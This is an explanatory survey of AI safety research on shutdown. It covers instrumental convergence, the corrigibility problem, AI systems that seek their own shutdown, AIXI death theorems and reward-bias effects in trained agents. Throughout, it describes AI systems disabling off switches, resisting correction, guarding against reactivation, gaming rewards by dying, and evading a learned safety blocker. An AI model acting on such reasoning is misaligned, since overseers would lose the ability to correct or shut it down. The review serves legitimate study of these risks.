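# AI systems that do not want to exist, and whether they fail differently from self-preserving ones

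## Why AI systems are expected to preserve themselves

AI safety is the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. Since the late 2000s, much of its theory has relied on the prediction that a capable system with almost any goal will try to keep itself running, because it can do little to achieve that goal once it is off. Such a system is called self-preserving. A smaller body of work considers the opposite case, a system that would rather not run. Whether such a system poses new dangers, or the same dangers for different reasons, depends on the reasoning behind the standard prediction and where that reasoning is weak.

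### Goals, utility and reward

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) treats talk of what a machine "wants" as shorthand for how it behaves. A game-playing program acts as if it wanted to checkmate its opponent, and that description is enough to predict its moves. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else.

Decision theorists represent an agent's goals with a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent is rarely certain what an action will cause, so it multiplies each outcome's number by the probability that the action leads to that outcome, then adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility. Decision theorists call an agent rational if it takes the action with the highest expected utility.

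In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives", Omohundro (2009) argues that we should expect machines to behave this way because an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy. A system able to inspect and improve itself would have reason to remove such inconsistencies.

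A system's goal can differ from its reward, though people often confuse the two. Reward is a number that a training process assigns to behaviour, and the process adjusts the system to earn more of it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) retells the case of an agent that was rewarded in training for opening chests with keys. The agent came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

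### The coffee machine

The best-known example comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In his 2016 *Scientific American* essay "Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?", he imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Nobody has built in a wish to survive, but the robot still has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off.

Suppose a robot fetching coffee values a delivered coffee at 1 and everything else at 0, and there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.9. If it stops to disable the switch, and the delay carries a 1% risk of failing to deliver, its expected utility is 0.99, so it disables the switch. Russell made the same point with a toy model in a public exchange among AI researchers, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between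 LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. If a human has any chance of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human, the best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing that button. The result is simple mathematics, but it depends on the coffee being the only thing of value in the model.

Coffee is just one goal among many, of course. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the general version, which goes roughly as follows.

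1. A system has a final goal that reaches some way into the future.
2. If the system is still running later on, it can take further actions that make the goal more likely.
3. Shutdown rules those actions out, so in most situations shutdown makes the goal less likely.
4. Staying on is therefore useful to the system as a means, even if it places no value on survival as such.
5. Steps 1 to 4 hold for a wide range of final goals and situations.
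6. A system intelligent enough to work this out is likely to act on it.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals make the same means useful. Bostrom's list of such means includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged, but it also breaks into other machines, copies itself and steals resources to serve its goal of playing chess. This wider pattern is usually called power-seeking, the pursuit of resources, influence or freedom of action that would serve many goals. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, describes power-seeking as a generalisation of self-preservation, since an agent that is off has no power.

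In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concluded from this that existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, is the "default outcome" of creating a machine superintelligence. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests that inference by picking an agent's desires at random and asking which choices instrumental rationality then favours. Gallow finds some biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and another, which Bostrom had conjectured, towards keeping one's present desires.

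Bostrom qualifies the argument by noting that a program that can duplicate itself has reason to protect its goal, but need not preserve any particular copy of itself as long as something capable keeps pursuing that goal. The argument also applies only to systems whose goals concern the future. Yann LeCun, who had directed AI research at Facebook, objected in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that once a robot has brought the coffee, it has no more reason to survive and anyone can turn it off. That is true if the robot is certain it has finished, but Bostrom's example of a system that has to make exactly 32 paperclips shows what can happen if it isn't. After making them, the system can keep using resources to recount them, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. If it has no competing goal, it never has a reason to stop checking.

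### The shutdown problem

If the prediction is right, an off switch offers less protection than it seems to, because a capable system may interfere with it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this into a design problem. They asked for a utility function under which a system:

- shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button;
- has no incentive to prevent the pressing of the button;
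- has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause others to press it;
- builds other systems only if those also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

In Thornley's shorter version, the agent must shut down on command, neither prevent nor cause the command, and otherwise be competent. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, adds that "shut down" must mean a safe suspension to disk that leaves no hidden copy behind to carry on the old goal.

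An obvious design gives the system one payoff for ordinary work while the button is unpressed and another for shutting down once someone has pressed it. The trouble is choosing the second payoff. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10 and the button has a 50% chance of being down by the next step. The system can interfere at a cost of 1 to its work, which moves that chance to 10% or to 90%. The expected utilities come out like this:

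| Payoff for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press | Cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

The figures are invented, but Soares and colleagues prove the pattern. If the payoff for shutdown is too low, the system gains by protecting itself from its programmers, and if it is too high, the system gains by bringing the shutdown about, perhaps by alarming them into it. In their simple model, setting the shutdown payoff equal to the most the system could get from its work removes both incentives, as in the middle row. Such a system is shutdown-indifferent, meaning it has no preference about whether it keeps running. They still had no utility function that met all five requirements.

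Thornley finds a similar problem for a wider class of agents, including some that do not maximise expected utility. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one state of the shutdown button to the other. If it is also patient enough to be useful, it will accept losses now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the greater the losses it will accept.

### Survival for one goal, survival for all of them

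The most direct recent challenge is *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, June 2026). It starts from the problem's role in debates about existential risk, where it is meant to answer the objection that people could simply switch off a dangerous AI system. Answering that objection requires showing that it is difficult to build a competent system that would accept shutdown when its own actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, not just that systems sometimes avoid shutdown.

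Thorstad points out that showing survival helps with one goal does not show that it helps with everything an agent cares about, taken together. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because the welfare of others, fairness and the law also matter to Thorstad. The same argument applies to the coffee robot. Suppose it has a second goal, respecting people's control over it, and disabling the switch lowers its utility by 2 on that goal. Disabling the switch then yields 0.99 minus 2, or −1.01, compared with 0.9 for leaving it alone. Whether the robot resists therefore depends on what else is in its utility function and with what weight, which steps 1 to 5 above do not specify.

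Thorstad also argues that even if agents with many different sets of goals would avoid shutdown during ordinary work, they might not avoid it when doing so would mean the end of humanity, because a catastrophe would wreck many of those goals. To conclude that they would, one has to assume either that the agent gives human welfare no weight of its own or that its other goals can outweigh a catastrophe. Those are strong assumptions, and Thorstad objects that people rarely state them, let alone defend them. He accepts that experiments have caught some current models resisting shutdown, but not in situations where humanity's survival was at stake.

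An urgent request to shut down also gives a system information about what might happen if it keeps running, and a system that cares about the result may then prefer to be off. Russell's own remedy relies on this. In his essay, he proposes machines that aim to satisfy human values while remaining uncertain what those values are. Such a machine would treat a person reaching for the switch as evidence of a mistake it would want to avoid.

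### Which systems would need switching off

Much of this can be accepted, but the best reply is that the systems in the situation Thorstad describes would not be a fair sample of all possible systems. A system that gave human survival its proper weight and understood the effects of its actions would seldom be about to cause a catastrophe. The systems that people would urgently need to switch off are therefore disproportionately ones whose goals came out wrong, and it is far easier to believe that those systems give human welfare little weight.

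AI systems may sometimes end up with the wrong goals. Soares and colleagues expect programmers to become less likely to specify goals perfectly at the first attempt as those goals grow more complex. Thornley adds that training is a huge automated process of trial and error, and that the engineers who oversee it have little idea what happens inside the resulting system. LeCun responded to this sort of worry by saying that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine open-ended objectives and no safeguards. He added that Facebook had stopped maximising clickthroughs some years before. Russell replied that the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, and was fortunate that it could still change it.

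Thorstad replies that language models understand morality rather well, which makes crude misreadings of a goal less likely. When he asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a system can understand what its makers intended and still pursue something else. Soares and colleagues argue that an agent that discovers its programmers meant to give it a different goal has, by default, a reason to stop them from correcting the error, because the correction would make its present goal less likely to be achieved.

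The reply does not cover a system with decent goals that could still head for disaster because of a false belief. Thorstad seems to be right that an emphatic request to stop would often work in that case. The reply also lacks an estimate of how often training produces goals that are wrong enough to matter, and without one, nobody can get from "likely among badly misaligned systems" to "likely overall". The argument therefore supports only the conditional prediction that a system that plans ahead will resist shutdown if it expects its goals, taken together, to be better achieved while it is on.

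### Turning the preference around

That condition can also fail in the other direction. Under the assumptions of Thornley's First Theorem, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to cause the pressing if it prefers the button pressed. The bottom row of the table describes an agent that prefers the button pressed.

A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023), which Thorstad discusses, suggests that agents that seek shutdown would be rare. Suppose a reward function makes shutdown the best choice in some new situation. If the reward for being off is swapped with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, shutdown is no longer best for a sufficiently patient agent. If training is equally likely to produce either version, shutdown is best at most half the time, and less often the more such states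 there are. Thorstad rejects the premise of equal likelihood because training generalises, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will not steal an albino one either. He is criticising the claim that systems will resist shutdown, but his objection applies equally to confidence that they will never seek it, because both depend on what training teaches.

Soares and colleagues and Thornley all count causing one's own shutdown as a failure. Thorstad leaves that requirement out because an agent about to cause a catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. Conitzer goes further and considers giving a system the goal of being off as a safety measure. Their disagreement concerns systems that would rather not run, which the coffee argument never had to consider. The question is what such a system would do about that preference, and whom its actions would affect.

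## What it can mean for an AI system not to want to exist

A wish not to run can take several forms, which are easy to confuse because most of them can lead the system to press an off-button. They differ in how the system ranks four possibilities: it never runs at all, it stops now for good, it stops now and someone runs it again later, or it keeps running.

### Systems with no wish to end

A shutdown-indifferent system has no preference between stopping now and continuing to run. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an AI whose makers keep someone at a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first hint of defection. To keep the AI from seizing the detonator, Armstrong proposed making it indifferent to being destroyed.

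Soares and colleagues build a version of this into the utility function by compensating the system when someone presses its button. If the button stays unpressed, the system gets the value of its ordinary work. If someone presses it, the system gets the value of shutting down properly plus a correction:

correction = (expected value of work if the button stays unpressed) − (expected value of shutting down if someone presses it)

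The system then won't sacrifice any of its work just to change the chance that its shutdown button is pressed, but it may still shut itself down. Suppose its work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it does nothing, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value of its work in the unpressed case rises to 10. The correction then gives it 10 in the pressed case too, so it builds the arm and shuts itself down whenever the coin lands tails.

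Thornley distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap. A system with a preferential gap between two options prefers neither, and a slight improvement to one need not change that. An indifferent system, by contrast, would prefer being off if being off came with any bonus at all. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose experiments Thorstad describes, trained simple agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. If a run could last two steps or five, an agent was meant to choose each length half the time, even if the longer run would let it collect far more coins. Thorstad objects that this wastes coins. Such an agent can also cut its run short half the time without wanting to end, so stopping early is weak evidence that an agent wants to end.

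A system can also accept shutdown when told to, without otherwise wanting it. Thorstad compares this to a dog with something disgusting in its mouth. The dog wants to eat it, but when told "drop it", would rather drop it. Similarly, a system can prefer to keep running, but prefer stopping to ignoring a request to stop.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) distinguishes obeying a shutdown instruction, which it calls shutdown instructability, from shutting down when the overseer's values call for it, which it calls shutdown alignment. In one example, a shutdown-aligned system manipulates the person in charge and disobeys that person's instruction, but still works out what the person values and shuts down when it should. In both cases, the system stops because of what someone else wants.

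### Shutdown as a means and as a goal

Other systems seek shutdown because it gets them something. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent can start out indifferent to shutdown, lose expected utility as events go against it, and then shut itself down to avoid the loss. Slime Mold Time Mold's blog post *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* gives some cruder examples, taken from DeepMind researchers' list of programs that exploited loopholes in their tasks. An agent playing Road Runner killed itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2. A program playing Bubble Bobble died on purpose so that the game would move it to the spot where players come back to life. Neither program was averse to running, and neither would have had a reason to die if dying hadn't helped it in the game.

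If shutdown is the final goal, no such change removes the reason to seek it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, and suggest defining shutdown as the system's use of computing power falling below a threshold. They recognise that training could produce a different goal. A system rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may come to care about the button itself, and so have a reason to disconnect it and keep pressing it. Conitzer also sees a risk that a system that cares only about being off may choose a destructive way to shut down, and suggests making the goal to shut down by pressing the button.

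A system might instead find each moment of running bad. Slime Mold Time Mold suggests a machine that loses points for every second it is active and can put itself to sleep. Suppose each hour of running is worth −1 and each hour off is worth 0. A system that has run for three hours ends on −3 if it stops now for good, and on −5 if it runs for another two hours first. A system that only wants to be off at some point would rate these two outcomes equally.

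On the same scale, never having run would be worth 0, so this system also ranks its own creation as a loss. But a system can wish it had never been created without wanting to stop. Suppose a system counts its creation as −100 and each further hour as +1. It would rather never have existed, but now that it exists, it wants to keep running. The reverse is also possible. *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, a post on the forum LessWrong about systems that want to shut themselves down, suggests giving such a system positive utility for having been created. It would then be glad to have run and still want to stop.

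### Off for a while or off for good

Goldstein and Robinson divide shutdown goals into temporary and permanent ones. A system that wants a temporary shutdown may first set up cyber defences so that nobody can permanently disable it while it is off. They think this is most likely if the system has a second goal, such as making paperclips, that it can pursue only once it is running again. They expect a system that wants permanent shutdown to take fewer such precautions.

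Part of their case is that a system can't wrongly believe it has shut down. Descartes argued that anything that thinks can be certain it exists, so if shutdown means ceasing to exist, a system that can still wonder whether it has shut down knows it hasn't. This argument works well for a system that wants to be off at least once, but it is much weaker for one that wants to be off for good, because that system's doubt is about what other people will do after it shuts down. It can't check that once it is off, so it has to do any checking beforehand.

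The formal literature largely avoids this problem by assuming that death is permanent. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define an agent's death as the point after which it receives no observations and takes no actions. They show that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, death is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and that always gives zero reward. Real AI systems rarely end so permanently, because their weights, the numbers that training produced, usually remain on a disk.

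The possibility of being restarted can change how a system uses an off-button. Consider again the system that loses 1 point for every hour it runs and has run for three. If it stops now and someone runs it for ten hours next year, its total will be −13. If it first spends two more hours making sure that nobody can run it again, its total will be −5. A system that is penalized for running may therefore choose to run for longer, and how it prevents a restart matters a great deal to anyone able to restart it.

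A Slime Mold Time Mold post makes a similar point about sleep. A machine that wanted a very good sleep might build a secure chamber and robotic guards, and kill everyone who could disturb it. The post claims that a machine that only wanted to die would need none of that. This is true of a machine that cannot be restarted, or does not care whether it is. But for a program with weights on a disk, the difference between sleep and death is whether someone runs it again. If it wants to be off for good, it has the sleeper's reason to stop people from disturbing it, whatever its designers call the goal. The guards would keep the sleeper from being woken, whereas the cyber defences that Goldstein and Robinson describe ensure that the system can wake up again.

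Goldstein and Robinson also mention in a footnote that training might accidentally produce a system that wants to maximise the number of times it shuts down. Such a system would want to be reactivated, since it can't shut down again until someone restarts it.

### What the system counts as itself

Two systems that both want to be off for good may still disagree about what has to end. The scope of the wish could be any of the following:

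- this run, meaning one unbroken stretch of computation;
- this instance, which keeps its own memory and may go through many runs;
- the stored weights, from which anyone who has the file can start new instances;
- copies, meaning other instances started from the same weights;
- successors, meaning systems that this one builds or that people develop from it.

A commenter on *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* asked how far a trained wish for shutdown would spread. The system might only want to "make it stop", or it might also want this line of memory never to wake again, or want the same end for other instances, other AIs, or agents in general. The commenter predicted that unless the wish was fully short-sighted, the system would blow up the world in the course of ending itself. That seems hasty, because a system that cares only about one line of memory might be content once someone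 had deleted a few files, and it need not care how many other instances were running.

In *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026) give one account of what such a line of memory would have to include. Their "functional self" has four parts: treating certain contents as one's own, memories of one's past, beliefs about oneself, and goals. In an agent built on a language model, the memories sit mainly in external files and in the text the model is currently reading, so replacing the model leaves most of these contents in place. By this account, someone could delete the weights without ending the self, or end it by wiping the files while the weights kept serving other users. Yoshizawa and Kanai also hold that the similarity and role of the contents matter, regardless of where they came from. A copy rebuilt from old logs could therefore count as the same self, in which case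 deleting every original file wouldn't guarantee that the self was gone for good.

It isn't always clear what counts as shutting down, even for a single program. An agent that overwrites itself with a program that does nothing passes Goldstein and Robinson's test, because its computing use drops. The same LessWrong commenter raised the possibility that an agent could instead rewrite itself into a different, active agent. It would fail the test, yet it might regard its old self as gone and its goal as achieved. The operators would then have a running system that may have no wish to stop. Soares and colleagues found a similar difficulty with an agent that is halfway through constructing a building when it receives the shutdown signal. Halting its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the building down safely might require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

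It is harder still to say what not existing would mean for a swarm of model calls. Programs such as AutoGPT call a language model repeatedly, pass the output of one call to the next and keep notes in files. If the "self" is a single call, it shuts down constantly without trying, because each call ends within moments. If the self is the whole arrangement, it might count as off when no call is in progress, when the scheduling program stops, or when nothing adds to the notes any more, although a call could still act on the old notes. If the self is the weights, and the model runs on another company's servers, the program may have no way to erase them. It's also unclear whether a compressed or retrained version of the model would count. No fact about the software seems to settle these questions, so the answer depends on whatever notion of itself the system picked up in training. If a swarm produces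 many variants of itself and some don't inherit the wish to end, those variants will keep running after the others have shut down.

Goldstein and Robinson worry that a system might regard splitting into two as a kind of death. If it also wanted to end, it would have a reason to copy itself, and each of the two resulting systems would have the same reason to split again. After ten rounds there would be 1,024 systems running, each regarding its predecessor as dead. A system might even think it ceases to exist whenever it changes, in which case it would get what it wanted without doing anything.

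The opposite view, which a reviewer suggested to Goldstein and Robinson, is that a system is identical with all its copies or with all similar versions. Goldstein and Robinson call this particularly dangerous, because such a system might try to destroy the whole world to make sure that all of itself was off. The danger depends on treating which self something is and how many times that self exists as the same question. Yoshizawa and Kanai separate the two. In their account, two systems with the same contents are the same functional self but two separate candidates for having a good or bad life. A system that accepted this could call a copy "me" and still want only its own instance to end.

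A system that cares only about its own shutdown might still act to shut down others. Conitzer's example uses evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it would be evidence for. Such a system has a reason to help similar AIs shut down, because its doing so is evidence that they are helping it. Conitzer thinks that a goal of shutting down "without outside help from other AIs" might remove this incentive.

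Goldstein and Robinson expect a shutdown-seeking system to build helpers that also seek shutdown, because it has the same reasons people do to avoid building a helper with the wrong goal. But unlike people, who go on living with the systems they build, a shutdown-seeking system needs its helpers to behave only until it is off, and it may not care what they do afterwards.

### The view that nobody should exist

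The widest scope on the commenter's list, agents in general, is close to anti-natalism, the position in moral philosophy that coming into existence has negative value, at least for human beings. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that shares human values and understands them better than people do. It finds that conscious creatures suffer much more than they realise, gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, and reasons that no one can suffer from not existing. It therefore concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. Metzinger argues that people can't accept this because evolution has given them an "existence bias", a readiness to do almost anything to prolong their own lives.

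Metzinger offers this as a thought experiment, not a prediction. Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, objects that the outcome depends on how the AI's makers taught it ethics. If the AI learned people's values from their actual choices, it could never conclude that their wish to live was a bias. If it instead worked out what better-informed people would want, it could do so in many ways, with different results. Gloor seems right, which means that intelligence alone wouldn't lead an AI to anti-natalism.

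The superintelligence's conclusion is about other beings, and it is little evidence of whether the machine itself wants to run. Metzinger remarks that a fully rational superintelligence would have no trouble ending its own existence if it saw good reasons to. But it might also see good reasons to keep running for centuries while it patiently makes its case. An existence-averse system can want its own running to end without objecting to anyone else's life. The remedies differ too, since a promise never to run the system again might satisfy an existence-averse system but would not address an anti-natalist's objection.

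### The kinds side by side

The table gives the simplest response in each case, for a system that has a working off-button within reach.

| What the system is like | If offered an off-button | If also told that someone may run it again |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to shutdown | Gives up nothing to press it or to protect it | No change |
| Accepts shutdown when told | Leaves it alone until told | Still stops when told |
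| Seeks shutdown as a means | Presses it if that avoids a larger loss | Considers whether the loss will be waiting when it returns |
| Wants to be off at least once | Presses it | Presses it, perhaps after guarding against deletion if it has other goals |
| Wants to be off for good | Presses it if it expects to stay off | May wait, to make reactivation less likely |
| Finds each moment of running bad | Presses it at once | Weighs extra running now against the running it could prevent later |
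| Wishes it had never been created | Depends on how it rates further running | Depends on how it rates further running |
| Thinks nobody should exist | Presses it only if it can do no more for its cause | May welcome the chance to do more |

From here on, "aversion" and "existence-averse" refer to systems that find each moment of running bad, whatever the reason. In discussions of reactivation, the terms also include systems that want to be off for good, since these count any later running as a loss. "Shutdown-seeking" refers to any system whose final goal is shutdown, including one that doesn't mind being turned back on. Thornley uses similar terms differently, calling an agent "shutdown-seeking" if it reliably tries to get its shutdown button pressed, for whatever reason, and "shutdown-averse" if it reliably tries to prevent this, which is nearly the opposite of "existence-averse."

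None of these definitions requires the system to be conscious. Martin and colleagues note that an agent doesn't even need an explicit representation of death to seek or avoid it, because the values it attaches to running and to stopping are enough. The risk to people depends only on what the system does, but an existence-averse system might also suffer, which the Meeseeks post lists among the possible downsides of building one. Yoshizawa and Kanai think such a system's interests might deserve moral weight even if we don't know whether it can suffer, because some theories of welfare count frustrated desires as bad for whoever has them, with or without experience. Other philosophers reject those theories.

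## When a reward-maximising agent prefers to end

Whether a reward-maximising agent prefers to run or stop can depend on how much reward being off counts as, even if nobody chose that number deliberately. Martin and colleagues show this for AIXI, an idealised mathematical model of a learning agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it is defined precisely enough to prove results about its behaviour.

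### Death as missing input

AIXI and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The agent then chooses its next action based on everything that has happened so far. If a percept never arrives, the agent has nothing to respond to and the exchange stops, which Martin and colleagues call death.

AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Its hypotheses about the world are programs, and some programs stop producing output partway through. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so AIXI has to include them. If it gives 60% to one percept, 30% to another and nothing to any others, 10% is missing. Martin and colleagues use the definition to interpret the missing 10% as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step.

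Death is equivalent to a permanent state with a reward of 0 (Theorem 5 in the paper) because an agent's value is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by its probability. A missing percept adds nothing to that sum, and neither does a percept with a reward of 0.

### Moving the zero point

Two of the theorems concern an agent that already knows its environment and has at least one action whose value isn't 0. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that is certain to kill it at once, because death is worth 0 and another action is worth more (Theorem 7). If all its rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it has one, because 0 is then the highest value available (Theorem 8).

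For example, suppose living on brings a reward of 0.2 at every step. Martin and colleagues measure value as a weighted average of future rewards, so living on is worth 0.2. Now subtract 1 from every reward:

| Rewards | Living on | Dying | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0 | Lives |
| 1 subtracted from every reward, death still at 0 | −0.8 | 0 | Ends itself |
| 1 subtracted from every reward and from death | −0.8 | −1 | Lives |

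The agent's world is the same in every row. In the last row, living is still 0.2 better than dying, as it was at the start, because the same number is subtracted from both. In the middle row, the number is subtracted only from living, so anything over 0.2 would have been enough to make the agent end itself.

Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change which plan is best, but here it can, because death has no explicit reward and stays at 0 while the other rewards shift. Doubling every reward wouldn't change the best plan, since twice 0 is still 0.

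Most reward schemes contain both positive and negative numbers, which neither theorem covers, but the comparison with 0 still applies. Suppose an agent receives −0.5 at each of the next ten steps and 0.2 at every step after that. If it values each step 1% less than the one before, its future is worth about 0.13 and it chooses to continue. If it values each step 10% less, its future is worth about −0.26 and it ends itself. This second agent would continue if the ten negative steps were already behind it, so it is not existence-averse in the way that an agent whose rewards are all negative is, for which every further step is a loss.

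Positive rewards don't guarantee that an agent will be careful, either. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an agent that can earn 1 per step safely, or 2 per step with a 50% chance of ending each time. Each step counts half as much as the one before. Playing safe is worth 1 and gambling is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. But if the risky reward were above 3, gambling would be worth more, even though the agent values being alive.

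Hutter is an author of both papers, but in the later one Wyeth and Hutter are more sceptical that missing probability means death. They know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide, and a hypothesis that stops making predictions may just be a poor one. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and they study a cautious rule under which the agent assumes the worst possible continuation. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the worst continuation is 0 forever, which gives the same values as death. If they run from −1 to 0, the worst is −1 forever, and the agent has no reason to seek it out, as in the last row of the table. Theorem 8 therefore depends on counting the missing probability as an ending worth 0, although Wyeth and Hutter concede that treating it as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

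The dispute matters less for a machine with a real off switch. Shutdown is an actual event that the machine can predict, and its preference depends on how much it values being off compared with running.

### What a survivor learns

AIXI has to learn about its environment, and it can only learn from steps it survives. Suppose an agent starts by giving equal weight to two possible worlds, which are identical except that one carries a 10% risk of death at every step. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky world by 0.9, so it gives that world a probability of 26% after 10 steps and about 0.5% after 50. If the risky world is the real one, the next step is still 10% likely to kill the agent.

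Theorem 10 shows that, in general, as the agent goes on surviving, its belief in the risky world can only fall relative to its belief in the safe version. Only dying would be evidence for the risky world, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Theorem 11 shows that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, shrinks towards zero however great the true danger is.

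AIXI learns about its own survival only from the actions it takes. Martin and colleagues imagine a world in which one action is perfectly safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. An AIXI with positive rewards never jumps, so it never gets evidence about the cliff and can go on believing that jumping would kill it. It learns that it will live forever, but not that it would survive every action.

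Neither theorem depends on whether the agent wants to live, so an agent that wants to die will also come to believe that the deadly actions are mostly ones it hasn't tried. Martin and colleagues don't discuss this odd consequence. Suppose an agent with negative rewards thinks there is a 50% chance that its off-button works nine times in ten, and a 50% chance that the button does nothing. If it presses the button and survives, it will think there is only about a 9% chance that the button works. It then has reason to try some other method, even if the button does work and a second press would very probably kill it.

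### From ideal agents to trained ones

Martin and colleagues warn that the agents people build may behave differently, but researchers have found the same zero-point problem in small trained agents. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied agents that learn by imitating an expert. A network is trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent earns reward when the network classifies its behaviour as the expert's. Common versions of the method gave a reward of 0 for everything after the end of an episode (one run of the task), often without anyone choosing to.

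In imitation learning, one popular reward formula never gives a negative number, so agents can collect more reward by delaying the end of an episode. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with an expert that goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. By their figures, the expert's route earns about 0.77, while going back to state 1 once before finishing earns about 1.06. Another popular formula gives only negative numbers, which encourages agents to finish early. With a formula that allows both signs, agents still often learned to end the episode instead of learning to imitate the expert. An untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so its early rewards were mostly negative.

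*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these tendencies survival bias and termination bias. They are common enough that *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a pair of tests for them. Every step is worth +1 in one test and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well on the −1 test and badly on the +1 test, whatever else it has learned. As a remedy, Kostrikov and colleagues propose learning a reward for the state after the end instead of leaving it at 0 by default.

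The zero point does affect trained agents, but it would be a stretch to say that these agents want to die. The end of an episode is a reset of a simulation, and training reinforces behaviour that hastens or delays it. Language models resemble AIXI even less. Much of their reinforcement training compares the reward for each answer with the average for other answers to the same prompt, so a constant added to every reward cancels out. A penalty for each step of a long task would not cancel in the same way, and it could teach a model to finish sooner. Whether the model came to value finishing the task, stopping or something else that usually accompanied them would depend on how the training generalised, as it did for the agent that learned to value keys over chests.

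The theorems describe what a system will do if it compares running with being off and acts on the comparison. They show that the result can flip for reasons unrelated to the task, and Martin and colleagues suggest using this flip as a safeguard. But the theorems don't establish which values training will produce, or whether a trained model will make the comparison at all.

### Agents that died for points

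Some older game-playing agents died on purpose. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) explains why the Road Runner agent on DeepMind's list earned a higher score by dying. Dying at exactly the right moment sent it back to repeat part of level 1, where it scored more than it could on level 2, which takes a long time to master. This was closer to a restart than to death in the sense that Martin and colleagues use, because percepts and rewards kept arriving afterwards.

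Saunders and colleagues tried to stop the agent from losing lives on level 1. A person watched its first four and a half hours of play and blocked any move that would lose a life there, and then a network trained on those decisions took over. This worked for about the first 16 million frames of training. The agent then learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The network apparently failed to classify such an unusual position as dangerous, and the death rate rose to nearly what it would have been without oversight. Correcting mistakes in the network's training data cut the rate by a factor of 20. The agent had found the gap by trial and error rather than by planning, and the extra points reinforced the behaviour.

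A Tetris program in Slime Mold Time Mold's selection from the list avoided losing by pausing the game indefinitely just before a loss. The program itself kept running.

### Why indifference is a narrow target

A slight shift in the rewards can turn an agent from avoiding death to seeking it, and Soares and colleagues show how hard it is to set the rewards so that it does neither. In the earlier example, where ordinary work was worth 10 and interfering with the button carried a penalty of 1, the system leaves the button alone if shutdown is worth between 7.75 and 10.25. If the penalty is only 0.1, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. If there is no penalty, shutdown must be worth exactly 10.

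The right reward for shutdown can also become wrong when the system's prospects change. Suppose shutdown gives the system a reward of 10, and interfering to prevent or cause it again reduces the system's reward by 1. If good luck then raises the value of its work to 15, it gains by preventing shutdown. If a setback instead lowers that value to 8, it gains by causing shutdown. In both cases its incentives change even though nobody has reprogrammed its attitude to shutdown.

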